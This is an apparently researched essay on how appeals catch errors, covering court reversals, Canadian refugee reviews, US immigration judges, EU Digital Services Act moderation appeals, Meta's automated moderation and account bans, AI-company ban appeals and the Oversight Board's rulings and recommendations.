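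Deference is easier to test, because a surge in immigration cases let Huang study its effect on other appeals. Some judges had long suspected that heavy caseloads were making appeal courts more deferential. In 2002 the federal immigration agency began rushing through its backlog of deportation cases, and tens of thousands of immigrants took their cases to the courts of appeals. Most of these cases went to the Second Circuit and the Ninth, which includes California, and raised each court's caseload by more than 40%. Huang compared reversal rates in ordinary civil appeals, which had nothing to do with immigration. The rate fell in those two circuits and stayed roughly level in the others.

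The Second Circuit had been through something similar between 1996 and 1998, when vacancies built up until five of its 13 seats were empty. Reversals fell, then rose again once the Senate filled four of the seats. Party politics can't easily explain this, because both the departures and the new appointments made the court more Democratic. The formal rules of deference are also unlikely to have changed sharply and then changed back within two years.

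Some people seem to have lost appeals they would have won in a quieter year. Huang measured outcomes, not accuracy, so the busy courts could in principle have cut only their mistaken reversals, but it would be odd if judges had become more accurate with less time for each case. The number of civil appeals did not change suddenly, so losing parties may not have noticed that their chances had fallen.

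There is also strong evidence that judges' attitudes affect appeals. *Judges Judging Judges* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2025) studied more than 400,000 federal appeals from 1985 to 2020. Three judges hear a typical appeal, and courts assign them more or less at random, so differences between panels should come from the judges and not the cases. When presidents of one party had nominated all three, the panel was 3.5 percentage points more likely to reverse a trial judge nominated by the other party. The gap was wider in published decisions after 2000, where all-Democratic panels reversed Republican nominees about 13 points more often than all-Republican panels did. The baseline reversal rate in those decisions was 37%, which is high partly because courts tend to publish their opinions in novel or disputed cases. The effect also appeared in cases with no obvious ideological content, which suggests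 that judges were favouring their own side's nominees as well as their own view of the law.

According to *Circuit Effects*, some Supreme Court justices are twice as likely to affirm a decision if it comes from the circuit where they used to sit.

A trial judge's politics can also be useful information for an appeal court. Haire, Lindquist and Songer, in *Appellate Court Supervision in the Federal Judiciary*, examined published civil rights decisions from 1971 to 1999 and found that appeal courts were more likely to affirm a trial judge who had ruled against his or her own preferences. That may be a sensible shortcut, because a conservative judge who sides with a civil rights plaintiff has probably seen a strong case.

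Judges' attitudes explain which lower-court judges get reversed better than they explain why reversals are so rare. Hostile panels reverse more often and friendly ones less often, so over many appeals the two effects partly cancel out. Status quo bias and omission bias would always favour affirming, but they are hard to detect in real courts because each case has only one lower-court verdict. Edwards (2019), in *Why Appeals Courts Rarely Reverse Lower Courts*, therefore ran an experiment with law students and political science majors, randomly varying which side had won in the lower court. The lower-court result had a significant influence on who won the appeal.

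Edwards estimates that this bias may inflate affirmance rates by as much as 7%. If courts now affirm about 90% of verdicts, they would affirm 83% or 84% without it, and the reversal rate would rise from 10% to 16% or 17%. That is a large increase in reversals, but courts would still affirm more than four in five verdicts, and most of the affirmance effect would need another explanation. Experienced judges may also be less influenced by the first verdict than students are, or more influenced because they are so used to affirming.

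### A second judge to check the first

None of this shows how many errors survive. To find out, someone would have to review the cases the courts turned away, and a two-stage procedure in Canada comes close to making this possible.

The Immigration and Refugee Board decides who qualifies as a refugee. It accepted about half of all claims during the period studied in *Judicial Errors* (Norris, 2017), but acceptance rates varied widely between officials. Between 2006 and 2010, an official at the 10th percentile of acceptance rates accepted 16% of claims, and one at the 90th accepted 82%. One official rejected all 169 claims he received over three years. The Board did not assign claims at random, so the officials' cases may have differed, but Norris doubts that this could explain such a wide range.

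About 65% of rejected claimants went on to the Federal Court. A judge first read the papers and decided whether the claimant had an "arguable case". If not, the claim was over, and the judge gave no written reasons. If so, the case went to a full hearing, usually before a different judge. At both stages, judges were supposed to defer to the Board, so the claimant had to show that its decision was unreasonable, not merely wrong. Winning usually sent the claim back to the Board for a different official to decide afresh, rather than bringing refugee status.

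Norris used the second judge's decisions to assess the first judge's. Suppose two first-stage judges each let through 20 cases out of 100, and 12 of one judge's cases succeed at the hearing but only six of the other's do. The court assigned files almost at random, so both judges started with similar cases, and the one with 12 successes was evidently better at recognising strong ones. More lenient first-stage judges also sent weaker cases to a hearing, and the results give some idea of how such cases fare. Norris fitted a statistical model to these patterns to estimate what would have happened if the remaining cases had got a hearing.

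If every claimant had received one, the court would have overturned an estimated 19.4% of the Board's refusals. It actually overturned about 6%. From 1995 to 2012, roughly 11,400 cases would have succeeded instead of 3,700, a difference of 7,700 families. The first stage therefore stopped about two-thirds of the cases that would have won. This is surprising because claimants should need only an arguable case to pass the first stage, so a judge who applied that test well would let nearly all the winners through.

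The problem is partly the court's design. A claimant needed approval from two judges in turn, and either judge's refusal was final, so the court reviewed only the first judge's approvals. Good cases were rejected, as Sah and Stiglitz's comparison of hierarchies and polyarchies would predict, and Norris cites their work for this reason.

The judges were also inconsistent. Two first-stage judges who approved the same share of claimants would still disagree on 13.2% of all cases, and each would reject 58% of the cases that the other approved. Norris's *Three Essays in Applied Microeconomics* (2018), which includes a revised version of the paper, also reports about 13% and describes it as roughly halfway between perfect consistency and deciding by coin flip.

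Norris found no sign that some pairs of judges agreed unusually often, as they would have if judges had differed mainly in their legal philosophy. This suggests that most of the inconsistency came from judges misreading the strength of individual cases. Another judge might not make the same mistake, so a second look at the refusals should recover some of the lost cases. If the first judge lets through a third of the potential winners, and a second judge independently lets through a third of the rest, 56% of them will reach a hearing. The true figure would probably be lower, since some strong cases look weak on paper to every judge.

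Judges also became much more consistent in their first year and kept improving for at least ten years. In their first five years they were less consistent when they were busy, but experienced judges were equally consistent under heavy and light workloads. A 1988 reform that let a committee of legal experts veto unqualified candidates produced more consistent judges.

The 19.4% estimate extrapolates to cases that no second judge heard, and it relies on assumptions about how judges make mistakes, including that the two judges' errors are unrelated. It also treats the second judge's decision as correct, although second judges make mistakes too. Some of the extra successes would be false reversals, and some claimants with good cases would lose at the hearing. Norris's data also come from the Federal Court, so they can't show how many of the 35% who never applied would have won.

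### Judges whose decisions nobody appeals

In the United States, many errors in immigration cases seem never to reach an appeal. Immigration judges decide whether to order people deported, and immigrants can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals. *Immigration appeals process lacks consistency, fairness, research shows* (Parker, 2015) describes David Hausman's study of more than two million cases from the early 1990s to 2014, using records he obtained through a freedom of information request. Some judges ordered deportation up to three times as often as their colleagues, yet the Board was no more likely to reverse them.

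Hausman found a reason for this besides the possibility that the harsh judges heard weaker cases or were strict but correct. They also worked faster, and in some courts they finished cases months or even years sooner than other judges. He studied only immigrants who were never detained, and they needed time to get a lawyer, because a lawyer costs thousands of dollars and it takes a while to raise the money or find someone cheaper. Immigrants without lawyers rarely appeal, so the Board rarely saw the orders that harsh judges had issued quickly.

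An invented example shows how this can hide a difference between judges. Two judges each hear 1,000 similar cases. The lenient one orders 250 deportations, and 100 of those people appeal. The harsh one orders 750, but only 60 appeal. The Board reverses 10% of the appealed orders from each judge, so they look equally good. But 690 of the harsh judge's orders were never reviewed, compared with 150 of the lenient judge's. The 60 appeals are also a poor sample of the harsh judge's work, because they come mostly from people whose cases lasted long enough for them to find a lawyer.

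Other research makes it unlikely that the harsh judges' cases were so different. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, in *Refugee Roulette*, conclude that the result of an asylum claim depends largely on which official decides it, and that a clerk often assigns that official at random. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* reports that a typical asylum seeker might have a 15% chance of success before one judge and a 71% chance before another in the same court.

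A gap like that implies a minimum number of mistakes, whatever the reversal rate. If the two judges receive comparable claims, and one grants 15% and the other 71%, they would disagree on at least 56 of every 100 claims. One of them must be wrong each time, so their error rates add up to at least 56%, though we can't tell from this which judge is making the errors. The calculation also assumes that every claim has one right answer. Fischman, in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, separates error from indeterminacy, where the law allows more than one result. Even if half of the disagreements were due to indeterminacy, the two error rates would still add up to at least 28%.

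Hausman's findings do not fit well with Shavell's model, in which the cost of an appeal keeps out people who know they lost fairly. In the cases Hausman studied, appeals keep out people who lack money and time, and who may well have good cases. Judges also have some control over whether people appeal, because refusing to postpone a hearing makes an appeal less likely. Shavell argued that the threat of an appeal makes adjudicators more careful, but the judges who most needed that threat could have faced it least. Ranking judges by their reversal rates would not have revealed this problem.

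The two countries' lost cases call for different remedies. In Canada, most rejected claimants asked for a review, so better or additional readers at the first stage could have found more of the errors. In the American system, improving the Board would not help people who never reach it. Hausman mainly proposes that the government provide immigrants with lawyers. He also suggests making it easier to apply for permission to stay and changing the standard by which the Board reviews a judge's refusal to postpone a case. The details may differ now, because an interim rule of February 2026 changed the Board's procedures. The Center for Gender & Refugee Studies was among the groups that objected, in its *Comment on BIA Appellate Procedures IFR* (2026).

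His cheapest proposal is to review a random sample of judges' decisions about postponements. The sample would include the impatient judges' cases whether or not the immigrant had found a lawyer.

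## What do appeals against automated content moderation change?

Contesting a removed post takes far less time and money than contesting a deportation order, and many more people do it. In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users in the European Union appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaints systems. The platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The Commission presents the reversals as a success for users' rights, but a critic could count each one as a moderation mistake. Choosing between these readings would require knowing who appealed and what the second reviewer could see.

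### From the platform to an outside reviewer

In 2025 Facebook removed an artistic nude by a Czech photographer, who had blurred both nipples in line with Meta's rules. A moderator or classifier that removes such a picture may have little information beyond the picture and its caption.

A complaint under Article 20 gives the platform the user's side. The photographer can point out the blurring, which the platform can check against the picture, its reasons for the removal and the account's history, all of which it already has. The text of Article 20 reproduced by Prighter also requires the platform to give reasons for its decision, tell the user about outside bodies and have suitably qualified staff supervise the process.

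The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that on 30 November the European Commission gave Meta four months to make it simpler to report illegal content and to challenge moderation decisions. Reporting a post had taken between 11 and 20 clicks, and Meta has promised to make the reporting tool reachable within two clicks.

Under Article 21, the user can also go to an independent dispute body that a national regulator has certified. The user chooses the body and usually pays little or nothing, and the platform pays all the fees if the user wins, according to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. The photographer went to Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. Its reviewers independently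 decide whether the platform followed its own policies.

The outside reviewer can have less information than the platform, though, because the Centre can see a photo that Facebook has removed only if Facebook sends it. If the post is still online, the reviewers can follow a link. Meta did send the photographer's picture. The Centre overturned the removal and recommended showing the photo only to adults, and Meta restored it in March 2026, three months after the photographer submitted the dispute. The Centre takes 65 days on average to decide, which may be soon enough for a photographer but would have been too late for the Brazilian breast cancer campaign, which lasted a month.

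### How often platforms reverse themselves

The Commission's 30% figure is an average across very different services. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the reports that the largest platforms filed for the second half of 2025. Platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed their original decision, at least in part, in 39.1% of them. The reversal rate was 93.5% at the shopping site SHEIN, 46.2% at TikTok and 9.6% at YouTube. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints and disclosed no outcomes.

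The reversal rate is a poor substitute for an error rate, although the same page calls it the closest thing the law provides to a self-graded one. A high reversal rate at SHEIN could mean that it removes listings carelessly, that its sellers appeal only when they are sure of their case, or that it restores almost anything on request.

YouTube's rate is just as hard to interpret. In the same six months, YouTube received about seven million complaints and imposed 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded" ones. If those complaints were in fact unfounded, a careful reviewer would reverse very few decisions. But YouTube decides which complaints succeed and which are unfounded, so a reviewer who rejected nearly everything could produce the same rate and the same number of suspensions.

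Very few users take their dispute to an outside body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed, according to the European Commission. In the second half, users of all the largest platforms submitted 14,989 disputes, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints decided. The outside bodies decided 7,770 of these disputes, 85.5% of them against the platform.

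Shavell's theory would predict a high rate at this stage if users persist only when they have a strong case, but it doesn't explain a jump from 52% to 85.5% within six months. The two figures cover different sets of platforms, but the records of Appeals Centre Europe suggest a more important reason for the jump.

### Deciding without seeing the post

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers 10,285 decisions made in the year to March 2026. In 7,378 of them (72%), the platform had not supplied the content. If a platform does not supply it within 30 days, the Centre can make a "default decision" in the user's favour. The Centre reviewed the content in the other 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 (59%). Including defaults, users won 88% of all decisions.

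| Subject of the dispute | Decisions | Defaults | Reviewed | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended accounts | about 5,200 | about 5,100 | under 150 | 35% |
| The user's own content, removed | nearly 1,800 | about 1,200 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Someone else's content, left up | over 3,200 | about 1,100 | over 2,100 | 63% |
| All | 10,285 | 7,378 | 2,907 | 59% |

The Centre does not give totals for the first row, so the row shows what remains after subtracting the other two kinds of dispute. This remainder includes a few cases about pages and groups.

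The 59% overturn rate reflects reviewers' judgments of the posts they saw, whereas the 88% mostly reflects how often platforms sent nothing. These default decisions favour the user whether or not the platform was right, so on paper they have a catch rate and a false-reversal rate of 100%. If the Centre had seen every post, its overturn rate could have been anywhere from 17%, if the platforms were right in every default case, to 88%, if they were wrong in all of them.

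Defaults probably account for much of the jump to 85.5% too. The Centre began accepting disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025, at the very end of the first half of the year. They soon became its largest category, and nearly all of them end in default. Defaults also affect other bodies' figures. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, covers User Rights, the Berlin dispute body where Eder and Russo work. User Rights found against the platform in 84.4% of all concluded cases and in 72.1% of those that received a substantive legal review. In cases where the platform was supposed to hand over restricted content, User Rights made 66% of its decisions without the necessary information, and those decisions almost always favoured the user.

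The 59% mainly describes failures to remove posts, because about three-quarters of the cases the Centre reviewed were about posts that the platform had left up. The rate was 52% for removals alone, and 48% for removals under nudity rules, the rules that led to the breast cancer photo being taken down.

The overturn rate also depends on who complains. Three civil society groups brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about posts left up, and won 68%. Without these groups, the overturn rate for such posts would drop from 63% to a little under 60%. One, the Slovak association digiQ, won 84% of its disputes, mostly over hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that the platforms had never assessed. Groups like this know the rules and want to document failures, so they have good reason to pick clear cases. Their success is strong evidence that such failures exist, but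 it doesn't show how often platforms misjudge ordinary Slovak posts.

The 35% for suspended accounts is the least reliable of these rates, because it comes from fewer than 150 cases and the platforms determined which ones. Sometimes they told the Centre that they couldn't find the content, or sent the text of the user's profile instead. If the missing posts were random, 35% would be a fair estimate, and about 1,800 of the 5,100 defaults would involve a wrongful ban. If the platforms mostly sent content when the violation was plain, the number of wrongful bans would be higher. The Centre also asks only for the last post that led to the ban, which may not be enough to judge a ban for a series of posts.

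The Centre's reviewers can also be wrong. Its statistics record how often it disagreed with a platform, so they don't show its false-reversal rate. These bodies could have a reason to favour users, because users choose which body hears the case and platforms pay. The law tries to prevent this by requiring that members' pay not depend on the outcome, and regulators can withdraw a body's certification. Appeals Centre Europe also has a historical link to Meta. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act* notes that it started with a grant from the trust that runs the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded.

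### Rulings that platforms can ignore

A dispute body cannot force a platform to do anything. The platform must only engage with it "in good faith", which is a loose requirement. The Centre has sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three groups' cases and knows of only a handful that the platforms have carried out. In another batch, it reviewed 20 racist comments posted on Instagram around a Champions League football match and found that all 20 broke Meta's rules, but several stayed up.

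User Rights has better data because it routinely asks platforms what they did. In 64.9% of its cases, the platform ended up treating the content as User Rights thought it should. The figure was close to 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta. These figures overstate how often its rulings changed the outcome, since they include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform and nothing had to change. Eder and colleagues also give the share of complainants who got what they had asked for, which was 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and under 7% at Meta. Even a reviewer that is excellent at spotting errors will get few of them corrected if the platform acts on only one in ten of its rulings.

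Many of the successes come before the outside reviewer has ruled. At the start of a case, User Rights passes the user's explanation to the platform and asks it to reconsider. Platforms reversed themselves at this point in 35.8% of completed cases, though the share was over half at one platform and about 2% at another. Perhaps the prospect of a review gets someone at the platform to look properly for the first time, as seems to have happened when the Oversight Board selected the breast cancer photo. Or the platform may find it cheaper to give in than to argue, in which case the reversal isn't evidence that the first decision was wrong.

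*The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026) makes the best case for non-binding rulings. Hughes, who runs Appeals Centre Europe, argues that together they reveal patterns regulators can use, such as the 70% overturn rate for reported hate speech that platforms had left up. The law lists carrying out such rulings among the ways large platforms can reduce the risks they create, and platforms must publish the share they carry out. A well-reasoned ruling might also encourage a user to go to court. All of this puts some pressure on platforms over time, but it may not help a user whose account is still closed.

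### When software hears the appeal

Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. It said that in early tests the new systems had caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Before letting a system make real decisions, Meta compares the system's verdicts with those of its most experienced reviewers.

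By June, language models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests, and the company wanted to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, takes these figures from the Financial Times. Meta told the newspaper that its models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations. Some employees warned that the company was moving too fast with too little oversight.

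Even if Meta's figures are right, a model that is better than people at first decisions can be worse at reviewing appeals. Suppose people misjudge 10% of posts and a model misjudges 8.7%, which is 13% fewer. Users appeal 300 of the model's decisions, 100 of which are wrong. If a person reviews the appeals, and people's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the person will correct 90 wrong decisions and overturn 20 right ones, a net gain of 70. If a similar model reviews them, and its errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the first model's, it will correct about 18 and overturn three or four right ones, a net gain of about 15. In practice, people and models share some mistakes, so the real gap would be smaller.

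*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a July New York Times report on several users who had lost their accounts. One was Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business with her husband and had nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged her accounts for deletion over alleged fraud. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. Constantin describes the rejection as automated.

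Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. She sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until a newspaper intervened. In September a Toronto woman said she could reach only Meta's chatbots after the company closed her accounts, according to CP24's *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026).

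Meta replied that its older tools, not the new models, had banned all five accounts the Times raised. That may mean the new models did not make the original mistakes, but it does not establish who or what rejected the appeals.

Meta's statements differ on whether people make the final decision on appeals. In one document from March, Meta lists "making the final decision on appeals of account disablement" among the tasks of its expert teams. In its announcement the same month, Meta promised only that people would "continue to play a key role" in such decisions. News reports also differ. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times story, says that people usually handle users' appeals. According to Constantin, Meta's plans in March included having AI handle appeals.

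All of these accounts could be true if software screens the appeals and people decide the ones that get through. A user whose appeal failed the screening would then never have had a human decision. This matters legally in Hanson's case because she lives in Portugal, where Article 20 forbids platforms to decide complaints by automated means alone. She could also go to a dispute body such as Appeals Centre Europe, but Meta sent it the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. She would probably win by default but still not get her accounts back.

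Bell (2026) reports in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* that the Oversight Board also has "due process concerns" about Meta's account bans. Meta can provide prompt human review when the stakes are high enough. During Brazil's presidential election in October 2026, the electoral court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally. Wallace writes that Meta then listed measures including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts.

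### Appeals against bans at AI companies

AI companies also ban users of their own products. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes how many banned users appeal. It may ban an account for repeatedly breaking its usage policy, breaching its terms of service or signing up from a country it doesn't serve. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, users appeal by logging in with the banned account and filling in a form, and the Safeguards team can then investigate.

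The number of bans Anthropic reported rose from 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) to 1.45 million in the second half of 2025, and then to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of bans appealed | Share of appeals successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
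| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

The success rate of appeals tripled between the last two periods. The much larger wave of bans may have included more legitimate users, or reviewers may have become more willing to reverse bans. Either explanation seems more likely than a change in how readily users appeal, because the share of bans they appealed hardly changed. Some appeals may also have been pending when a period ended, which would make the rates slightly less accurate.

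Overturned bans were only 0.37% of all bans in the first half of 2026, but this share could understate the error rate because more than 96% of bans drew no appeal. Someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to contest losing them, and if most of the bans were of that kind, the true error rate could be very low. But a genuine customer might also switch to a competitor rather than fill in a form. Anthropic's three counts are consistent with either explanation.

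OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lets users appeal by email or through its support service. According to its *Transparency and content moderation*, OpenAI may reassess a decision in light of any additional information they provide. It also files reports under the Digital Services Act that cover complaints in the European Union.

### The decisions nobody contests

Meta estimates its wrongful removals without relying on appeals, by having people judge whether samples of the content it has acted on broke the rules. Under the process described in Meta's *Precision* (2025), two people may label an item, with a third to settle any disagreement. In the first results, about one removal in ten was a mistake, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). For the first half of 2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the share of correct removals at around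 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

In the European figures for late 2025, most of the large social platforms reversed between 30% and 46% of the decisions users contested, well above these error rates of 8% or 9%. The comparison is rough because Meta's samples are worldwide and cover only content, but it suggests that people with a real grievance are more likely to appeal, as Shavell assumed.

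The overturn rate still doesn't show what share of the errors appeals correct. Suppose Facebook removes 1,000 posts, 90 of them wrongly. If users appeal against 100 removals and Facebook rightly reverses 35, appeals have corrected 39% of the errors. If users appeal against only 20 and Facebook rightly reverses seven, appeals have corrected 8%, though the overturn rate is 35% in both cases. To measure the share corrected, Meta would have to follow the wrongly removed posts in its samples and report how many of their owners appealed and how many won. Its published counts of appealed and restored posts aren't enough, because Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* counts posts as restored even when the company found the mistake itself.

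An overall average can also hide poor results in one category. Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam items each quarter but fewer than ten million for violence and incitement, according to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025). The 91% therefore mostly reflects the categories with the most removals, and the rate for pictures of breast cancer symptoms could be far lower.

Samples of removals don't measure how many harmful posts stay up. Meta tracks those by estimating prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credits language models that closed gaps in enforcement. But Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) had announced in March that the company was starting to use AI to measure prevalence as well. If the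 AI that measures prevalence misses the same violations as the AI that removes posts, measured prevalence could fall even if users see just as much nudity as before. To rule this out, people who don't know how either system classified the posts would have to check a random sample of those that stayed up.

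## What has the Oversight Board's record shown?

A user whose appeal to Meta has failed can take the dispute to the Oversight Board, as the Brazilian user did with the breast cancer photo. Meta has committed to carrying out the Board's rulings on individual posts, whereas it often ignores Europe's dispute bodies. Few users get a ruling. The Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, a third more than in 2023, and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals, according to its *2024 Annual Report*.

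### How the Board takes a case

Users bring nearly all the cases. Meta can also refer its own difficult decisions, and did so eight times in 2024. The cases the Board hears aren't a random sample, because a committee of its members chooses them. In 2024, for example, the Board favoured cases about voter fraud, misinformation and political satire because there were many elections that year.

Most of the Board's effort goes into standard decisions, in which it examines in depth whether Meta was right to remove or allow a post and adds recommendations. It issued 32 of these in 2024. It also issued two expedited decisions, which are for emergencies and come within 30 days of the Board accepting the case. In 2023, it used an expedited decision to restore, with a warning screen, a video of a kidnapping during the Hamas-led attack on Israel. The other 31 decisions in 2024 were summary decisions.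 The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* defines these as cases in which Meta reversed its decision on a post after the Board had selected the case.

### How often the Board overturns Meta

The Board has overturned Meta in roughly three-quarters of its full rulings. By its own annual reports, it did so in 14 of its first 20 decisions and in nine of the 12 it published in 2022. The report for 2024 gives no rate. For more recent rulings, Meta's *Oversight Board*, a running list of cases, and the Board's decision pages together give the outcomes of 17 standard rulings between mid-2025 and autumn 2026. The Board overturned Meta at least in part in 13 of them, or 76%. (A ruling on two videos of harassment on buses is not in this count, because the Board's listing doesn't give its outcome.)

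The overturn rate would be higher if it included summary decisions, because Meta has already reversed itself in every one. For example, if the Board overturned Meta in 25 of its 34 standard and expedited decisions in 2024 (74%), adding the 31 summary decisions would raise the total to 56 of 65 (86%).

The outcome also depends on who brought the case.

| Source of the case | Overturned | Mixed | Upheld | Total |
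|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's referrals | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Other cases, nearly all users' appeals | 10 | 2 | 1 | 13 |

Seventeen rulings are too few to measure the gap precisely, but the way cases are selected could easily explain it. Meta may refer decisions that it expects the Board to uphold, or ones so difficult that either answer is defensible. The Board can choose from half a million user appeals and pick those where Meta looks wrong. Even if Meta had been right in 99% of the decisions that users appealed to the Board in 2024, about 5,600 would have been wrong, many times more than the Board could review in a year. Its overturn rate, like the US Supreme Court's, is therefore almost no guide to how often the first decision-maker errs.

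The Board has overturned both Meta's decisions to remove posts and its decisions to leave them up. Fortune (2021) reported that the Board's first rulings, in January 2021, overturned four of five takedowns, and one law professor expected the Board to be more protective of speech than Facebook. Users can now also ask the Board to take down posts that Meta has left up. The ten outright reversals since mid-2025 were split evenly between posts Meta had removed and posts it had left up.

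Some critics think the Board's reversals are mistakes. On 23 April 2025 it published 11 decisions, six of which overturned Meta's choice to leave content up. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, called this censorship. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected in particular to the Board's ruling against a Polish post opposing immigration. The post used the word "Murzynów", which some people in Poland consider offensive and others don't. Meta's regional team had not found that people consistently used it as a slur, and the Board may not have been better placed than that team to judge a Polish word. No independent panel checks the Board's rulings, so nobody knows how often its reversals are wrong.

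The wins for Meta in the table also include cases in which the Oversight Board upheld Meta's decision but found fault with its labelling or its rules. In the Philippines, Meta left up a manipulated video that appeared to show protesters supporting former President Rodrigo Duterte. The Board upheld that decision but found that Meta should have labelled the video as high-risk. In another case, the Board agreed that a German news outlet could show a Russian activist's torn passport, but told Meta to write an exception into its privacy rules for such reporting.

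### When Meta reverses itself

In a summary decision, Meta decides that its original decision was wrong after the Board selects the case and notifies the company, so the Board doesn't have to overrule it. Summary decisions made up 31 of the Board's 65 decisions in 2024. Meta probably reversed itself in some of the other cases too, because it sometimes does so in cases that still go on to a standard decision. In 2025, for instance, it had already restored an Argentine poem about political protest by the time the Board ruled.

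In these cases, Meta applies the same rules to the same post and reaches a different answer, most likely because someone finally looks at the post with enough time and skill. One video that Meta removed in 2025 showed a person carrying a bucket of water towards burn victims after a gas truck exploded in Mexico City. According to Meta's *Graphic Content in Awareness-Raising Context* (2026), the caption read "Mistakes you should not make", and the audio explained that the water would have introduced bacteria to the burns. A reviewer who glanced at the images without listening would have seen only injured people and missed the medical advice.

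Meta might also back down for tactical reasons. According to CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, a summary decision sets no precedent, involves no public comments and needs approval from only a panel of members, not the full Board. By conceding, Meta may avoid a full ruling and the recommendations that come with it, even if it still believes it was right. But many of its original decisions were hard to defend. For example, Meta had taken down two posts that reported a Kenyan minister's speech about protesters, and a video of an elderly person in Mexico holding a sign that offered chocolate in exchange for insulin.

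If lack of attention is the main cause, many similar errors must remain among the appeals that the Board never selects. Meta could estimate how many by reviewing a random sample of rejected appeals just as closely.

Adding reviewers does not always correct an error. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's five-year report of December 2025, describes a video from Nigeria that stayed up after three moderators reviewed it, even though it broke four of Meta's rules. The video showed two men who had been beaten for allegedly being gay, and it exposed their identities in a country that criminalises same-sex relationships. All three moderators may have missed the violations for the same reason, such as not understanding the language.

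Meta also tends to repeat its mistakes. Since the breast cancer photo case, the Board has taken up a video about breast self-examination, infographics on checking for testicular cancer, the fifteen breast cancer posts from autumn 2024 and, by October 2026, an educational video about the anatomy of the vulva. Meta restored the anatomy video behind a warning screen after the Board asked about it.

### Rulings on posts and recommendations on rules

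Paolo Carozza, a Board co-chair, has called it "a little bit of a fiction" that rulings on individual posts are very meaningful in themselves. He argues in Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* that cases matter mainly as a way to press Meta on wider problems.

The case of a Colombian cartoon about police violence supports his view. Meta keeps banks of images that human reviewers have judged to break its rules, and its software automatically removes every copy. A reviewer had added the cartoon by mistake. Robertson recounts in *The Meta Oversight Board says Facebook’s automated image takedowns are broken* that users appealed against 215 of the removals and won 98% of the time, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board took the case. The successful appeals gave Meta ample evidence of a mistake, but the software kept removing new copies. After the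 Board recommended a remedy, Meta built a tool to detect sudden spikes in wrongly matched content so that it can delete the faulty entry.

Meta must respond publicly to recommendations like this one within 60 days, but it can refuse to follow them. The Board's five-year report says that Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. The annual report gives a similar figure, 74%, but specifies that this includes recommendations still in progress and ones that Meta describes as work it already does. Its detailed table, from August 2025, shows a less favorable record.

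| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published evidence of full implementation | 60 | 19% |
| Published evidence of partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta reports it as done or existing work, without published evidence | 47 | 15% |
| Declined, omitted or reframed | 72 | 23% |

Published evidence therefore confirms full or partial implementation for only 34%. That is still 32 more recommendations than a year earlier.

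Meta counts recommendations differently from the Board. It had responded to 326 by the end of 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). An appendix by Meta gives the current status of 89 of them: 21 complete, 49 in progress, 17 long-term and two with no further updates planned. The appendix's 24% completion rate isn't comparable with the Board's figures because it covers only some of the recommendations.

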